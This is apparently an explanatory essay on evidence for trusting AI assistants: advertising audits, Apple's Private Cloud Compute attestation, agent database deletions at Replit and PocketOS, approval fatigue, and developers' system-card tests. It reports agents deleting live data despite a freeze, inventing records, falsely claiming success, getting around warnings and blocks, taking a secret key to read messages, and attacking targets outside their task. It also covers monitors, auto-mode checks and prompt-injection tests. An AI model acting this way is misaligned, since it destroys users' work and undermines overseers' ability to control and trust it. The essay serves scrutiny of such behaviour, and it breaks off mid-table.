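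On accounts with ads, advertisers gained 6 points more than other brands. Subtracting the 2 points they also gained elsewhere gives

(9 − 3) − (5 − 3) = 4

These 4 points appeared only for advertisers and only on accounts with ads. A new product or an uploaded catalogue should affect accounts with and without ads, so neither would easily explain the 4 points.

The auditor would need a lot of answers. With 1,000 in each of the eight groups, the 95% margin of error on the result is about 7 points either way, so a 4-point effect could easily be chance. With 10,000 per group, the margin is about 2 points. The true margins would be wider because answers about the same brand tend to resemble one another, so the audit would also need many brands.

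A Free account with ads turned off would probably be a better comparison than a Plus account, because paid plans may use different models from free ones, and OpenAI may update them at different times. It would also help if some advertisers agreed to start their campaigns on randomly chosen dates, so that campaigns would coincide with product launches only by chance.

The audit would still miss some kinds of influence. If OpenAI trained one model to favour advertisers and used it for everyone, recommendations of those advertisers would rise equally on both kinds of account and the audit's result would be zero. The 2 points in the example could include this effect. The audit would also miss favouritism that began before a campaign or extended to every business likely to advertise one day. New test accounts have no history, so they couldn't reveal influence that depends on what ChatGPT remembers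 about a user. A dishonest developer might also recognise the test accounts and treat them differently.

An auditor who only counted recommendations would miss the tactic that mattered most in Salvi and colleagues' experiment, so the auditor should also record caveats, the order of the options and how fully the answer describes each one. Detecting favouritism built into a shared model would require access to OpenAI's training data, hidden instructions and reasons for choosing one version over another.

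### Why disclosure is not enough

Labels are the usual remedy for a conflict of interest, but the book experiment gives reason to doubt that they work. With a warning and "Sponsored" labels, 55.5% of people chose sponsored books, compared with 61.2% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The true reduction might be as large as 12 points, but even then about half would have chosen a sponsored book.

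Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it, because the company still earns the same money from the same decision. The user learns that she should discount the advice, but not by how much. A reader of the cancer drug reports that Goldman cites has reason to be wary of one funded by a drug company, but can't tell whether independent researchers would have reached the same conclusion about that drug. ChatGPT's labels disclose even less, because they mark the ad but give the user no information about the answer above it.

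In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let someone who clicks an ad chat with an AI agent sponsored by the advertiser. Digiday's *OpenAI hasn’t ruled out ads in ‘dots’, its always-on AI assistant* reports that OpenAI may also bring ads to "dots", which can make purchases. OpenAI says it doesn't use information from a user's dot to target ads.

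Salvi and colleagues suggest going beyond labels by requiring companies to separate recommendations from commercial aims, or by restricting the persuasive techniques a shopping assistant may use. The law already places similar limits on some human advisers. Lawyers and trustees owe a duty of loyalty, so they must put the client's interests first and generally may not profit from their position without the client's informed consent. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed similar duties for online companies that hold people's personal data. Lina Khan and David Pozen object that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, whose interests may conflict with users'.

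A duty of loyalty could forbid the developer of an AI assistant to let payments affect the assistant's recommendations, whether through instructions, ranking or training. It would be harder to decide whether the duty allowed a labelled ad below an honest answer, or allowed the developer to consider revenue when choosing between models. If the duty worked, users could rely on the law, as a surgeon's patients do, rather than on the company's motives. But users who don't notice that an assistant has steered them won't complain, so enforcement would depend on audits and on regulators with access to the developer's records.

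## Apple's Private Cloud Compute

OpenAI's users have no evidence beyond the company's word that advertisers never see their conversations, but Apple has tried to back a similar promise with proof. Its AI features, called Apple Intelligence, run partly on the user's phone or computer, but harder requests go to larger models on servers called Private Cloud Compute (PCC). Before a device sends such a request, it checks the server's attestation, a hardware-based cryptographic proof of which software the server is running.

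### Why privacy promises are hard to check

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, published in 2024, makes three central claims about the design of PCC: it uses a person's data only to carry out her request, it deletes the data once it has returned the response, and nobody at Apple can see the data, not even staff with administrative access to the servers.

A request may include sensitive data, such as text from the user's messages or calendar. iMessage encrypts messages so that no computer between the sender and the recipient can read them. Apple can't protect requests the same way, because the model has to process the unencrypted request to answer it.

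An ordinary cloud service could make the same three claims, but outsiders couldn't check them. A software update might start recording requests by accident, or an engineer repairing a fault might copy some. The user would get the same answers either way, so her experience of the service is no evidence that it is private. A privacy policy is weak evidence, because a careless or dishonest company can write one as easily as a careful company can.

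### How a request reaches a server

PCC combines three standard tools. The first is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters called its hash. Any change to the file almost certainly changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

The other two tools, signatures and encryption, use a pair of linked keys, one private and one public. A computer signs a statement with its private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the statement. In encryption, anyone can scramble a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can read it.

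A request to PCC relies on all three:

1. The server measures its software. It computes hashes of the code it will run. Apple must have approved all of this code, and nobody can add to it while the server is running.
2. The hardware signs the measurement. A separate part of Apple's chip, the Secure Enclave, protects private keys that nobody can copy out of it. Apple issues a certificate for each server's keys after checking the hardware.
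3. Apple lists the software. It publishes the measurement of every release in a public log. The log is append-only, meaning that Apple can add entries but can't remove one without outsiders noticing.
4. The user's device checks the server. It compares the signed measurement with the log, and encrypts the request so that only servers with a listed measurement can read it.
5. The server answers. It decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the response and deletes the data. Whenever it restarts, it also discards the keys to its own storage, which makes anything left there unreadable.

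If Apple secretly added a function that copied requests, the software's hash would change. Users' devices would send nothing to the new version unless Apple listed it in the log. Once it was listed, researchers could examine the software and might find the function, and Apple couldn't quietly erase the entry afterwards. A dishonest company would therefore find this evidence much harder to produce than a privacy policy.

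An attacker might still take over a few servers by tampering with the hardware. To limit the damage, PCC makes it hard to steer a particular person's requests to those servers. The computers that route a request receive nothing that identifies the user, a relay run by another company hides the user's IP address, and the user's device encrypts each request for only a small group of servers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker controls one of 10,000 servers and that a device encrypts each request for five of them, chosen at random. The attacker's server could then read any given request with a probability of 5 in 10,000, or 0.05%. The chance that it could read at least one of r requests is

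1 − (1 − 0.0005)ʳ

For 1,000 requests, the chance that the attacker reads at least one is about 39%. The attacker could well read a frequent user's request, but couldn't choose whose requests to read.

### What outsiders can inspect

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes the materials the company made public in October 2024. Researchers can download the software for each release, check the log for consistency, and run a slightly modified version of the server software on a Mac. They can also read the source code for some of the parts that matter most to security. Apple offers up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs an outsider's code on PCC with full privileges, and up to $250,000 for one that exposes a user's request.

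Apple allows itself up to 90 days after listing a release in the log to publish the software, so devices may send data to a program that the public can't yet examine. The log would still preserve evidence of any misconduct, so it may deter Apple from cheating even when it doesn't protect the first users.

Researchers also have to work mostly with compiled programs, which are much harder to read than source code. According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay from late 2025, Apple's builds are not fully reproducible, so compiling the published source code may not produce a program whose hash matches the one in the log. A researcher who finds nothing wrong in the source code therefore can't be sure that the running program came from it.

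Early reactions from outsiders were favourable. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), which assessed only the published design, judged it far better than many existing ones, but pointed out that Apple couldn't keep its promise to retain nothing if it also used PCC to train models. In October 2024, 9to5Mac wrote that nobody had yet reported a vulnerability in PCC, but researchers had barely begun to examine the software.

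How far an absence of reported flaws should reassure a user depends on how hard people have looked. Let d be the probability that researchers would find a hidden function that copies requests if there were one. If they never report one by mistake, the absence of a report multiplies the odds that no such function exists by

1 / (1 − d)

For a user who starts at even odds, a d of 90% raises her confidence to about 91%, but a d of 20% raises it to only 56%. Apple's bounties and tools should increase d. But few people have the skills to use them, and an ordinary user can't estimate how thorough those people have been.

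### Whom users still have to trust

A signed measurement is only as trustworthy as the key that signed it. Apple makes the chips, certifies their keys and publishes the log, so it could in principle certify a key it had created outside the factory. A user's device might then accept a signed measurement from a computer without the protected hardware, and inspecting the software would not reveal this.

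Apple's safeguard is its process for certifying servers. It photographs the components during manufacture, several teams check each server again when it reaches the data centre, and an outside observer monitors these checks. The accounting firm EY examined Apple's controls over this process and concluded in its *Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026) that they were effective from May 2025 to April 2026.

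This is useful evidence on a point that cryptography can't settle, but its scope is narrow. EY did not examine the physical security of sites where other companies house some of the servers, and it gave no opinion on the performance or integrity of Apple's AI services. The report is also meant only for Apple, members of its security research programme and its business customers, and anyone else who reads it must agree not to rely on it.

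The user's device is another weak point, because it decides whether a server has passed the check, and Apple writes the software that makes that decision. If Apple sent a user an update that skipped the check, attestation would no longer protect that user. Apple has published source code for this software, but the lack of reproducible builds limits what researchers can conclude from it.

Users also have to trust the relay companies not to help Apple identify them. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* names Cloudflare and Fastly as the relay companies. Identifying users would require at least two companies to cooperate, which makes it harder to do and to keep secret.

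### The move to Google's data centres

PCC originally ran only on Apple's own chips. Business Standard's *Apple AI now runs on Google, Nvidia tech* reports that Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement in January 2026 to base Apple's next models on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. In June, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the most demanding requests would run in Google's data centres, using NVIDIA and Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip.

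Apple keeps control of the software, and its devices accept only software it has approved. To guard against tampered hardware, Apple keeps an append-only ledger of every Google Cloud machine in the system. For any component that could leak user data, attestation must also rest on hardware from at least two independent vendors. InfoQ (2026) explains that this prevents an attacker who compromises only Intel, only NVIDIA or only Google from defeating the attestation.

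In this respect, the new design could be stronger than the original, in which Apple alone vouches for the chips. But two vendors give much more protection than one only if their products don't fail together. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* cites 2025 research that broke security technologies from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel with less than $1,000 of equipment. The attacks required physical access to the machines, which Google has. Apple adds protections of its own, but the research shows that one method can defeat several vendors' products.

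The flyingpenguin blog post *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff* objects that the new servers don't use Apple's Secure Enclave, and that nobody outside Apple can confirm that the servers run the published source code. The second objection is correct about the source code, but Apple has also promised to publish the compiled programs, which researchers can compare directly with the log.

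Timing is a more serious concern. In June, Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections over a summer preview period and publish further research details later in the year. People who used the preview were therefore relying partly on Apple's promise, which attestation should make unnecessary.

Apple has also changed what PCC does. It revised its security guide in July 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' documents. The new contents list, which ConductAtlas reproduces, includes a component for longer conversations with "bounded cross-request state". This suggests a server can now keep some information between messages. This may be reasonable, since an assistant has to remember the start of a conversation, but a user who remembers Apple's 2024 promise to delete everything after each response might not expect it.

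Users may not know when PCC is protecting them. Mint's *Apple now asks users before sending Apple Intelligence requests to Google Cloud* (2026) describes a message that appeared when people used AI to draw shapes in Apple's office apps. The message said that their text would go to Google Cloud and that nobody would train models on it, but it did not mention PCC. Users couldn't tell from the message whether their text would get PCC's protections or only a contractual promise.

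### Google's and Meta's systems

Google introduced a similar system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud*, the system's protections ensure that user data is available only to the user. Outsiders have less evidence about this system than about Apple's. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* reports that Google had published no source code for it, only a summary of a review by the security firm NCC Group. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) says that Google commissioned the review, which covered the overall design and selected components. In the full report, NCC Group (2025) describes its coverage as reasonable overall but limited for a few components, including parts of the attestation. A review like this can find faults in the version it covers, but it doesn't let other researchers examine later versions.

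Meta's system, Private Processing, lets WhatsApp users ask an AI to summarise their unread messages without Meta seeing them. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), the user's phone checks the server's measurements against a log kept by another company, currently Cloudflare, so that it is harder for Meta to tamper with the log unnoticed. The log also covers model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds.

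Meta let outsiders examine the system before launch, and Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, eight of them highly severe. One was that the system didn't check whether an attestation was recent, so someone who had extracted a server's key could have kept using an old attestation to impersonate the server. According to heise online's *Writing Help*, the system also had no security checks at first on the NVIDIA chips that run the models. The article says Meta fixed most of the critical flaws before launch, while CyberInsider's *WhatsApp private inference pre-launch audit uncovered critical flaws* (2026) says Meta fixed all the issues. CyberInsider's claim seems too strong, because by late 2025 Meta had only partly solved one of the eight severe issues, the lack of reproducible builds.

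These findings show that a company can set out to build a verifiable system and still make serious mistakes that only specialists notice. They don't show that Meta's system is worse than Google's, whose software fewer people can examine. In a separate review, NCC Group (2025) concluded that Meta would have to open all the software to inspection and cover all of it by attestation before the system could be fully verified. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* ranks Apple's system first of the three, mainly for its physical security and research tools, but considers none of them fully verifiable.

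### A private assistant can still be disloyal

Attestation shows which program is running, but not whether its answers are good or serve the user's interests. A server could pass every check and keep users' data private, yet still recommend whichever hotel had paid Apple.

A program can undermine privacy while working as designed. Cryptography Engineering's *Apple's Siri AI, or more shouting into the void about private agents* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that plans a business dinner. It reads the user's messages to learn when the guests are free and what they can't eat, then sends thirty facts about them to an outside search engine to find a restaurant. PCC would keep Apple and Google from reading the messages on the server, but the search engine would still receive much of what was in them.

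A reader commented, without giving sources, that Apple's models have no access to the public internet and use an index that Apple maintains. If so, this particular leak is less likely. The general argument still holds, because a user can't learn from attestation whether the software's designers chose to send her data somewhere she wouldn't want it to go. Researchers might find out by reading the software, but they would then have to judge whether the design serves the user.

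Attestation suits privacy claims because those claims are about where data can go. Only certain parts of a program can store data or send it elsewhere, and engineers can keep those parts small enough to inspect. Apple left out general-purpose logging and remote access for this reason. If the remaining code can't copy requests, that holds whatever the requests are about.

There is no simple test for whether an AI model gives good advice. The right answer depends on the question, and the model's behaviour comes from billions of weights that nobody can read like instructions. Inspectors could confirm that all the weights matched those the developer had published and still not know whether training had taught the model to favour a sponsor.

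### Proving which model is running

The same method could support some claims that matter for competence and loyalty. A developer could publish the hash of a model's weights without revealing the weights. An independent laboratory could then test the model and record its hash, and users' devices could confirm that the same model was answering them. This would address a weakness of both track records and test scores, since a developer can replace a model without changing its name. A user who had checked 300 answers would know if the model had changed and a new count was needed.

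For a test result to apply to everyday use, the attestation would have to cover the software around the model and that software's settings, as well as the model's identity. GPT-6 Astra got two different scores on the same puzzle games, mainly because the software around it differed.

Hidden instructions are also text, so a developer could hash them. It could publish the instructions, or keep them secret and have an auditor confirm that they didn't favour advertisers. Users' devices could then check that the assistant was using those instructions. If parts of the instructions vary with the user's location or past conversations, the developer would have to attest the program that writes them instead. The check would also have to cover settings that staff can change while a server is running, which Apple's guide lists among PCC's features. Even then, payments could influence a shopping assistant's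 search results, its training or which model the developer releases.

The method is also less developed for assistants that use other companies' tools. *Confidential Computing Summit 2026* (2026), a talk from the field's annual meeting, lists several unsolved problems, including the lack of a standard way to prove in hardware which code such an assistant is running. If an assistant passes a task to a second company's system, a proof from the first company's server covers only the work done on that server.

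## Agents that act on a user's behalf

Attestation can show which software handled a request, but a user who gives an assistant a job also needs to know what it did. An agent is an assistant that takes actions, such as editing files or making purchases. A wrong answer usually does no harm until somebody acts on it, but an agent's mistake can take effect before the user knows about it. This happened in July 2025 to a customer of Replit, a company whose agent builds apps from plain-language instructions.

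### The Replit deletion

The customer was Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. He had spent nine days building an app when the agent deleted the app's live database. Most of what is known comes from his posts and screenshots, and from posts by Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, who confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes. His project's standing instructions required the agent to get explicit permission and to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (quoted in SFist, 2025). His company, SaaStr, counts eleven all-caps warnings during the freeze. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) instead links those warnings to the agent's creation of fictional records.

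None of these instructions limited what the agent could do. It had direct access to the live database, which the app also used for previews and testing, although Lemkin's team had assumed those used a separate database. Replit had no setting that enforced the freeze, so it depended on the model following the instruction.

Heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the agent, by its own account, ran the command "npm run db:push" after seeing what looked like an empty database. The deletion removed records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

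Lemkin learned what had happened largely by questioning the agent, which he says had already hidden faults with invented data and falsely reported that almost all systems were working. After the deletion, the agent told him that he couldn't roll the project back to an earlier saved state because every version of the database was gone, but the rollback worked. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described rollbacks as covering database changes. SaaStr reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so its claim about the rollback may have been a bad guess rather than an attempt at concealment.

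Accounts differ on who recovered the data. Gizmodo credits Lemkin, while a press report quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. The app was a demonstration that used real data, and Lemkin said he lost about 100 hours of work because of the incident.

Many reports featured the agent's confession that it had "panicked", but this is poor evidence of why it deleted the database. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* shows that Lemkin had asked the agent whether it deleted the database without permission during a freeze, and a sycophantic model might answer yes whatever had happened. Masad's confirmation is better evidence of the deletion, since his company ran the system and had a reason to play down the incident.

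According to Fortune (2025), Replit responded by starting to separate development databases from live ones automatically, improving rollbacks and developing a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making any. Replit also gave the agent access to its documentation. Separate databases are the strongest of these measures because they can keep an agent away from live data even if it misunderstands or ignores its instructions. SaaStr doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze, and Lemkin reported that the agent had broken another freeze on 20 July.

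### A similar case in 2026

Jer Crane's company, PocketOS, makes software that car rental firms use for reservations and payments. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane wrote that a single command from a coding agent called Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it. The agent sent the command to Railway, which hosted the data.

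Crane began rebuilding the records from payments, calendars and emails. The next day he announced that Railway had restored the data. According to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, he and Railway's chief executive both said the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in touch. Railway says it keeps disaster backups in addition to users' own.

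This agent also confessed, writing that it had "guessed instead of verifying", according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. That explanation may be true, but like other reasons an assistant gives, it may leave out what caused the behaviour. The restoration is better supported because both companies confirmed it.

Crane is a software founder, and most ordinary users would never give an agent access to a company's servers. They are more like his customers, who depended on a database that an agent could delete and probably had no evidence about what the agent was allowed to do.

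### Why delegation needs different evidence

Users can read the whole of an assistant's answer, but they see only part of the work when they delegate a task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100.

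Small risks add up over a long task. If each action independently has a 0.1% chance of doing serious damage, the chance that at least one does is about 1% for ten actions, 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. A user who would accept the risk of any one action may not accept the risk of the whole task.

An agent's final report gives the user little evidence if the agent writes much the same report after failure as after success. As an invented example, suppose a user is 80% confident that a job went well, and the agent reports success after 99% of good jobs and 70% of bad ones. A report of success raises her confidence only to about 85%. If a separate test passes after 99% of good jobs and 5% of bad ones, a pass raises her confidence from 80% to about 99%.

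### Approvals, logs, previews and undo

Four common protections do different jobs, and only three of them give the user evidence.

| Protection | What the user learns | How it limits harm | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval request | What the agent proposes to do | She can refuse | She doesn't understand the request or stops reading |
| Independent action log | What the agent did | It helps her find and repair damage | Nobody reads it, or the agent can alter it |
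| Preview | What the result should look like | She can reject a bad result | The preview leaves out some effects |
| Undo | Nothing about the agent | It reverses the damage | She notices too late, or the action can't be reversed |

Approval requests inform only users who understand them. Most people would not guess from "npm run db:push" that their records were at risk. The warning "this may delete 1,206 customer records" would be much better, provided that software other than the agent had worked out the consequences. Crane wants systems to prevent agents from confirming destructive actions themselves, for instance by sending the owner a text message first.

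A log is independent of the agent if the computer records each command as it runs and the agent can't edit the record. If the agent writes a summary instead, the user has to trust the agent's account. Replit's *Checkpoints and rollbacks* describes a mixture of the two, in which each saved state has an automatic timestamp and an AI-generated description. Each saved state also creates an entry in Git, a standard system for tracking changes to files, so someone who can read code can compare the description with the changes.

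Previews suit people who can judge a result but not the steps that led to it. Someone who can't read code can still see that a booking form is missing from a page. But the page may look right in a preview even though the agent has changed the data behind it. Previewing can also do damage if the preview uses the live database, as it did at Replit in July 2025.

Undo often covers less than users expect. Replit's rollbacks now leave the database unchanged unless the user selects an extra option, which restores only the development database. The user has to restore the live database separately and, according to Replit's *Data recovery*, may then need the company's help to recover the data that the backup replaced.

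### How undo lowers the threshold

Undo doesn't make an agent more likely to succeed, but by the earlier rule for relying on an answer, it lowers the probability of success that a user needs. Suppose a good job is worth G, a mistake costs L if she can't reverse it, and reversing it costs u. Let r be the probability that she notices the mistake and reverses it in time. The average cost of a mistake is then

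L′ = ru + (1 − r)L

and delegation pays if p > L′ / (G + L′).

For example, a user wants an agent to merge duplicate entries in her address book. A good merge saves her $10 worth of time, but a bad one takes $490 worth of time to repair by hand. If she can't undo the merge, the agent must succeed more than 98% of the time to be worth using. If she can always restore the old address book for $5 worth of time, the threshold falls to 33%.

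| Chance of noticing and reversing a mistake | Success rate needed | Average result if the agent succeeds 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | −$40.00 |
| 50% | 96% | −$15.75 |
| 90% | 84% | +$3.65 |
| 100% | 33% | +$8.50 |

Even if the user catches half of the mistakes, the threshold hardly changes, because the ones she misses do so much harm. A log or a preview can therefore make undo more valuable by helping her notice mistakes. Undo doesn't help once a document has leaked or someone has read an email.

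Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify 998,481 actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its models. Claude classified 0.8% of the actions, about 8,000, as irreversible. Anthropic often couldn't tell whether an action was real or part of a test.

### What users do as they gain experience

In the same study, Anthropic looked at how people supervise Claude Code, which at the time required approval before each action unless the user changed the setting. For this part, Anthropic used data from people who had signed up after 19 September 2025.

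| | Newer users | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude Code could act without any approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

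Anthropic interprets the table as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but people who don't approve each step also have more chances to interrupt. Interruptions aren't always safety checks either. People most often interrupted to supply technical context or corrections (32% of cases), and in 17% of cases they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months are also unusually heavy users, who may have wanted more automation from the start.

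### Experience or habit

Experienced users may check less because they have learned when the agent needs checking. Anthropic's expertise study gives this some support. Experts let Claude take about 12 actions per instruction, compared with five for novices, and got better results. In comparisons of similar kinds of work, 15% of novices' sessions ended in success with firm evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 28% to 33% for users at intermediate level and above. But the study rated users' knowledge of the task, not their practice with the agent, and Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts.

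Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests to carry out an action. They may be approving out of habit, but careful users would approve just as many if 97% of the requests were harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, however, perhaps because they give plans more thought or disagree with them more often.

To tell whether users review an agent's approval requests carefully or approve them out of habit, researchers have to know which requests are dangerous. Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

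This is the best evidence available that people approve by habit, but it probably overstates the problem. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. Those who got through 50 requests may also have been the quickest to click. Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the timing of the dangerous command at random, and it used the result to argue for replacing approval requests with its own automatic check.

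The experiment also measured fatigue within one session, not what people learn over months. To separate experience from habit, researchers could give new and experienced users both safe and dangerous requests at random points in their own projects, again without running the dangerous ones. If experienced users approved more of the safe requests than new users did, but no more of the dangerous ones, their reduced checking would be justified. Habit would be the better explanation if they approved more of both.

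### Handing approval to another model

In the automatic check, called auto mode, a second model examines potentially risky actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous or unauthorised. It caught 89% of the commands in the testers' experiment. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026, and announced in October that most Claude apps would follow.

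The second model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that those explanations might otherwise lead the checking model to make a bad decision. In the company's tests, including the agent's messages and tool outputs made the checking model worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. For the same reason, people reviewing an agent's work could reasonably look at what it did before reading its explanation.

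An early version of the checker missed 17% of 52 real cases of such overreach, most of which came from Anthropic's own staff. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, in which a web page or file contains hidden instructions meant to hijack an agent. With auto mode on, none of 720 attacks on three Claude models succeeded. By the rule of three, the success rate would be below about 0.4%, but the test repeated 72 scenarios ten times each, so the upper limit could be closer to 4%. The result also shows little about auto mode's effect, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded without it.

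Auto mode may well be safer than a tired person clicking "approve", but it requires the user to rely on a second model from the same developer, whereas an approval request would give her some evidence about each action. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. For smaller jobs, a user can let the agent work on a copy, keep a backup it can't reach, and check the result directly in the bank statement or address book before deleting the original.

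## Developers' own safety documents

Before letting an agent act, a user might want to know how it behaved in its developer's tests. Developers report this in a system card, a document that describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards.

OpenAI published four documents about the safety of GPT-6 Astra in the first three days of September 2026. *Path to Astra* (2026) explained why the company had delayed the model. The launch announcement followed two days later, along with the short *Safety overview* (2026) and the full *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI had more to explain than usual because Astra was the first model it judged able to find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Also, a few weeks earlier, agents running on other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during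 a test of their hacking skills.

### What OpenAI tested

Much of the system card concerns hackers, biological weapons and OpenAI's own security. But some of the tests are relevant to questions an ordinary user would ask, such as whether the assistant reports its failures and stays within its instructions. The table shows how often Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed five of these tests.

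| What a user might ask | Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it admit that it couldn't search? | A task that needs a search tool, with the tool unavailable | 77.8% | 1.6% |
| Does it accept a refusal? | A second model has just blocked a command | 5% | 0% |
| Does it stop at a warning? | An error or policy notice bars the way | 64% | 19% |
| Does it spend money without permission? | Office tasks designed to cause mistakes, with the usual rules about asking first | 7.4% | 4.3% |
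| Does it attack systems outside its task? | A very hard hacking task with an easier, forbidden target nearby | 55.4% | 0% |

OpenAI ran all five tests on tasks meant to provoke failures, and ran most of them without the finished product's safeguards. The rates therefore don't predict how often users would see such failures. They are good evidence that Astra behaves better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these tasks, but they are less reassuring about Astra's own behavior. Astra tried to get around a warning in nearly one run in five, though most of those warnings concerned low-stakes situations.

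In a larger test that came closer to ordinary work, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to AI agents, had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol redo the last step with simulated tools, and used an automatic monitor to flag misbehaviour. The monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. The monitor flagged lesser faults, such as overstating confidence and wrongly claiming success, far more often, in 13.6% of Astra's tasks and 19.5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. This is probably the most relevant result for a user deciding whether to believe an assistant that says it has finished, though it comes from software work at one company.

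Long jobs seem to make it harder for an agent to stay within its instructions. OpenAI tested dots, its always-on agents, on series of tasks where the limits on what an agent could do often changed between tasks without the user saying so. It found moderate overreach, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten.

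The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was one of several outside groups that also tested Astra before its release. It gave Astra simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. OpenAI's own hacking test had found no such attacks. The tests differed in several ways, so the results don't contradict each other, but they show that a score of zero on one test guarantees little about the result of another. OpenAI added a similar warning to the card on 9 September.

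### Anthropic's cards on the same points

Anthropic reports both progress and failures in its system cards. It found that Claude Opus 4.8 was much less likely than earlier Anthropic models to leave flawed code unreported, but that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5's internal activity indicated that the model recognised these actions as transgressions while taking them.

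Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reported no new concerning alignment properties. Anthropic later wrote in its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that it had become less certain because of recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. A reassuring card can thus go out of date within weeks, even if the model hasn't changed.

These results don't show how Claude ranks against Astra, because the companies used different tests. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 was better aligned than other developers' models, and OpenAI later called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Only one test in the table of alignment results in Astra's launch announcement includes models from other companies. It measures unintended harm when a model operates a computer, and OpenAI reports failure rates of 2.4% for Astra, 9.5% for Claude Fable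 5.1 and 11.5% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI ran the test itself. Even if the figures are right, they cover only one kind of behaviour, on tasks that OpenAI selected.

### What developers leave out

People are more likely to read a launch announcement than a system card, and Astra's announcement is the more flattering of the two. In it, OpenAI included both of Astra's zeros from the table above but left out the 19%. OpenAI also wrote that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor "based on tests that explicitly asked it to evade monitoring", although the system card reports that monitoring became harder in ordinary tests too.

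Even the headline result varies between documents. OpenAI reported on 1 September that GPT-5.6 Sol went after the forbidden target in 56% of runs, but the launch announcement two days later put the figure at 48%. The system card gives 55.4%, and 59.6% for an updated version of the test. OpenAI may have counted slightly different things each time. Astra's figure was always zero, so the main comparison holds, but a reader can't tell which figure best describes GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model.

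Companies also differ in how much they publish. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi contrasts Anthropic's 150-page card for that model with Google's brief overview of its Gemini 3 Pro tests. Both companies described some tests without giving results.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led by Stanford researchers, scores developers on how much they disclose about their models and business. In the edition published in December 2025, the average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The researchers had changed the questions and added companies, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the companies scored in both years disclosed less. A high score isn't evidence that a model is safe, since a company can thoroughly document an unsafe model.

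### Claims that outsiders could show to be false

In 2020, Miles Brundage and colleagues argued that AI developers should make verifiable claims. On this view, a useful claim is precise enough that it could be disproved by evidence available to outsiders. OpenAI's claims about Astra vary in how well they meet this test.

| OpenAI's claim | Precise enough to be shown false? | Can outsiders get the evidence? |
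|---|---|---|
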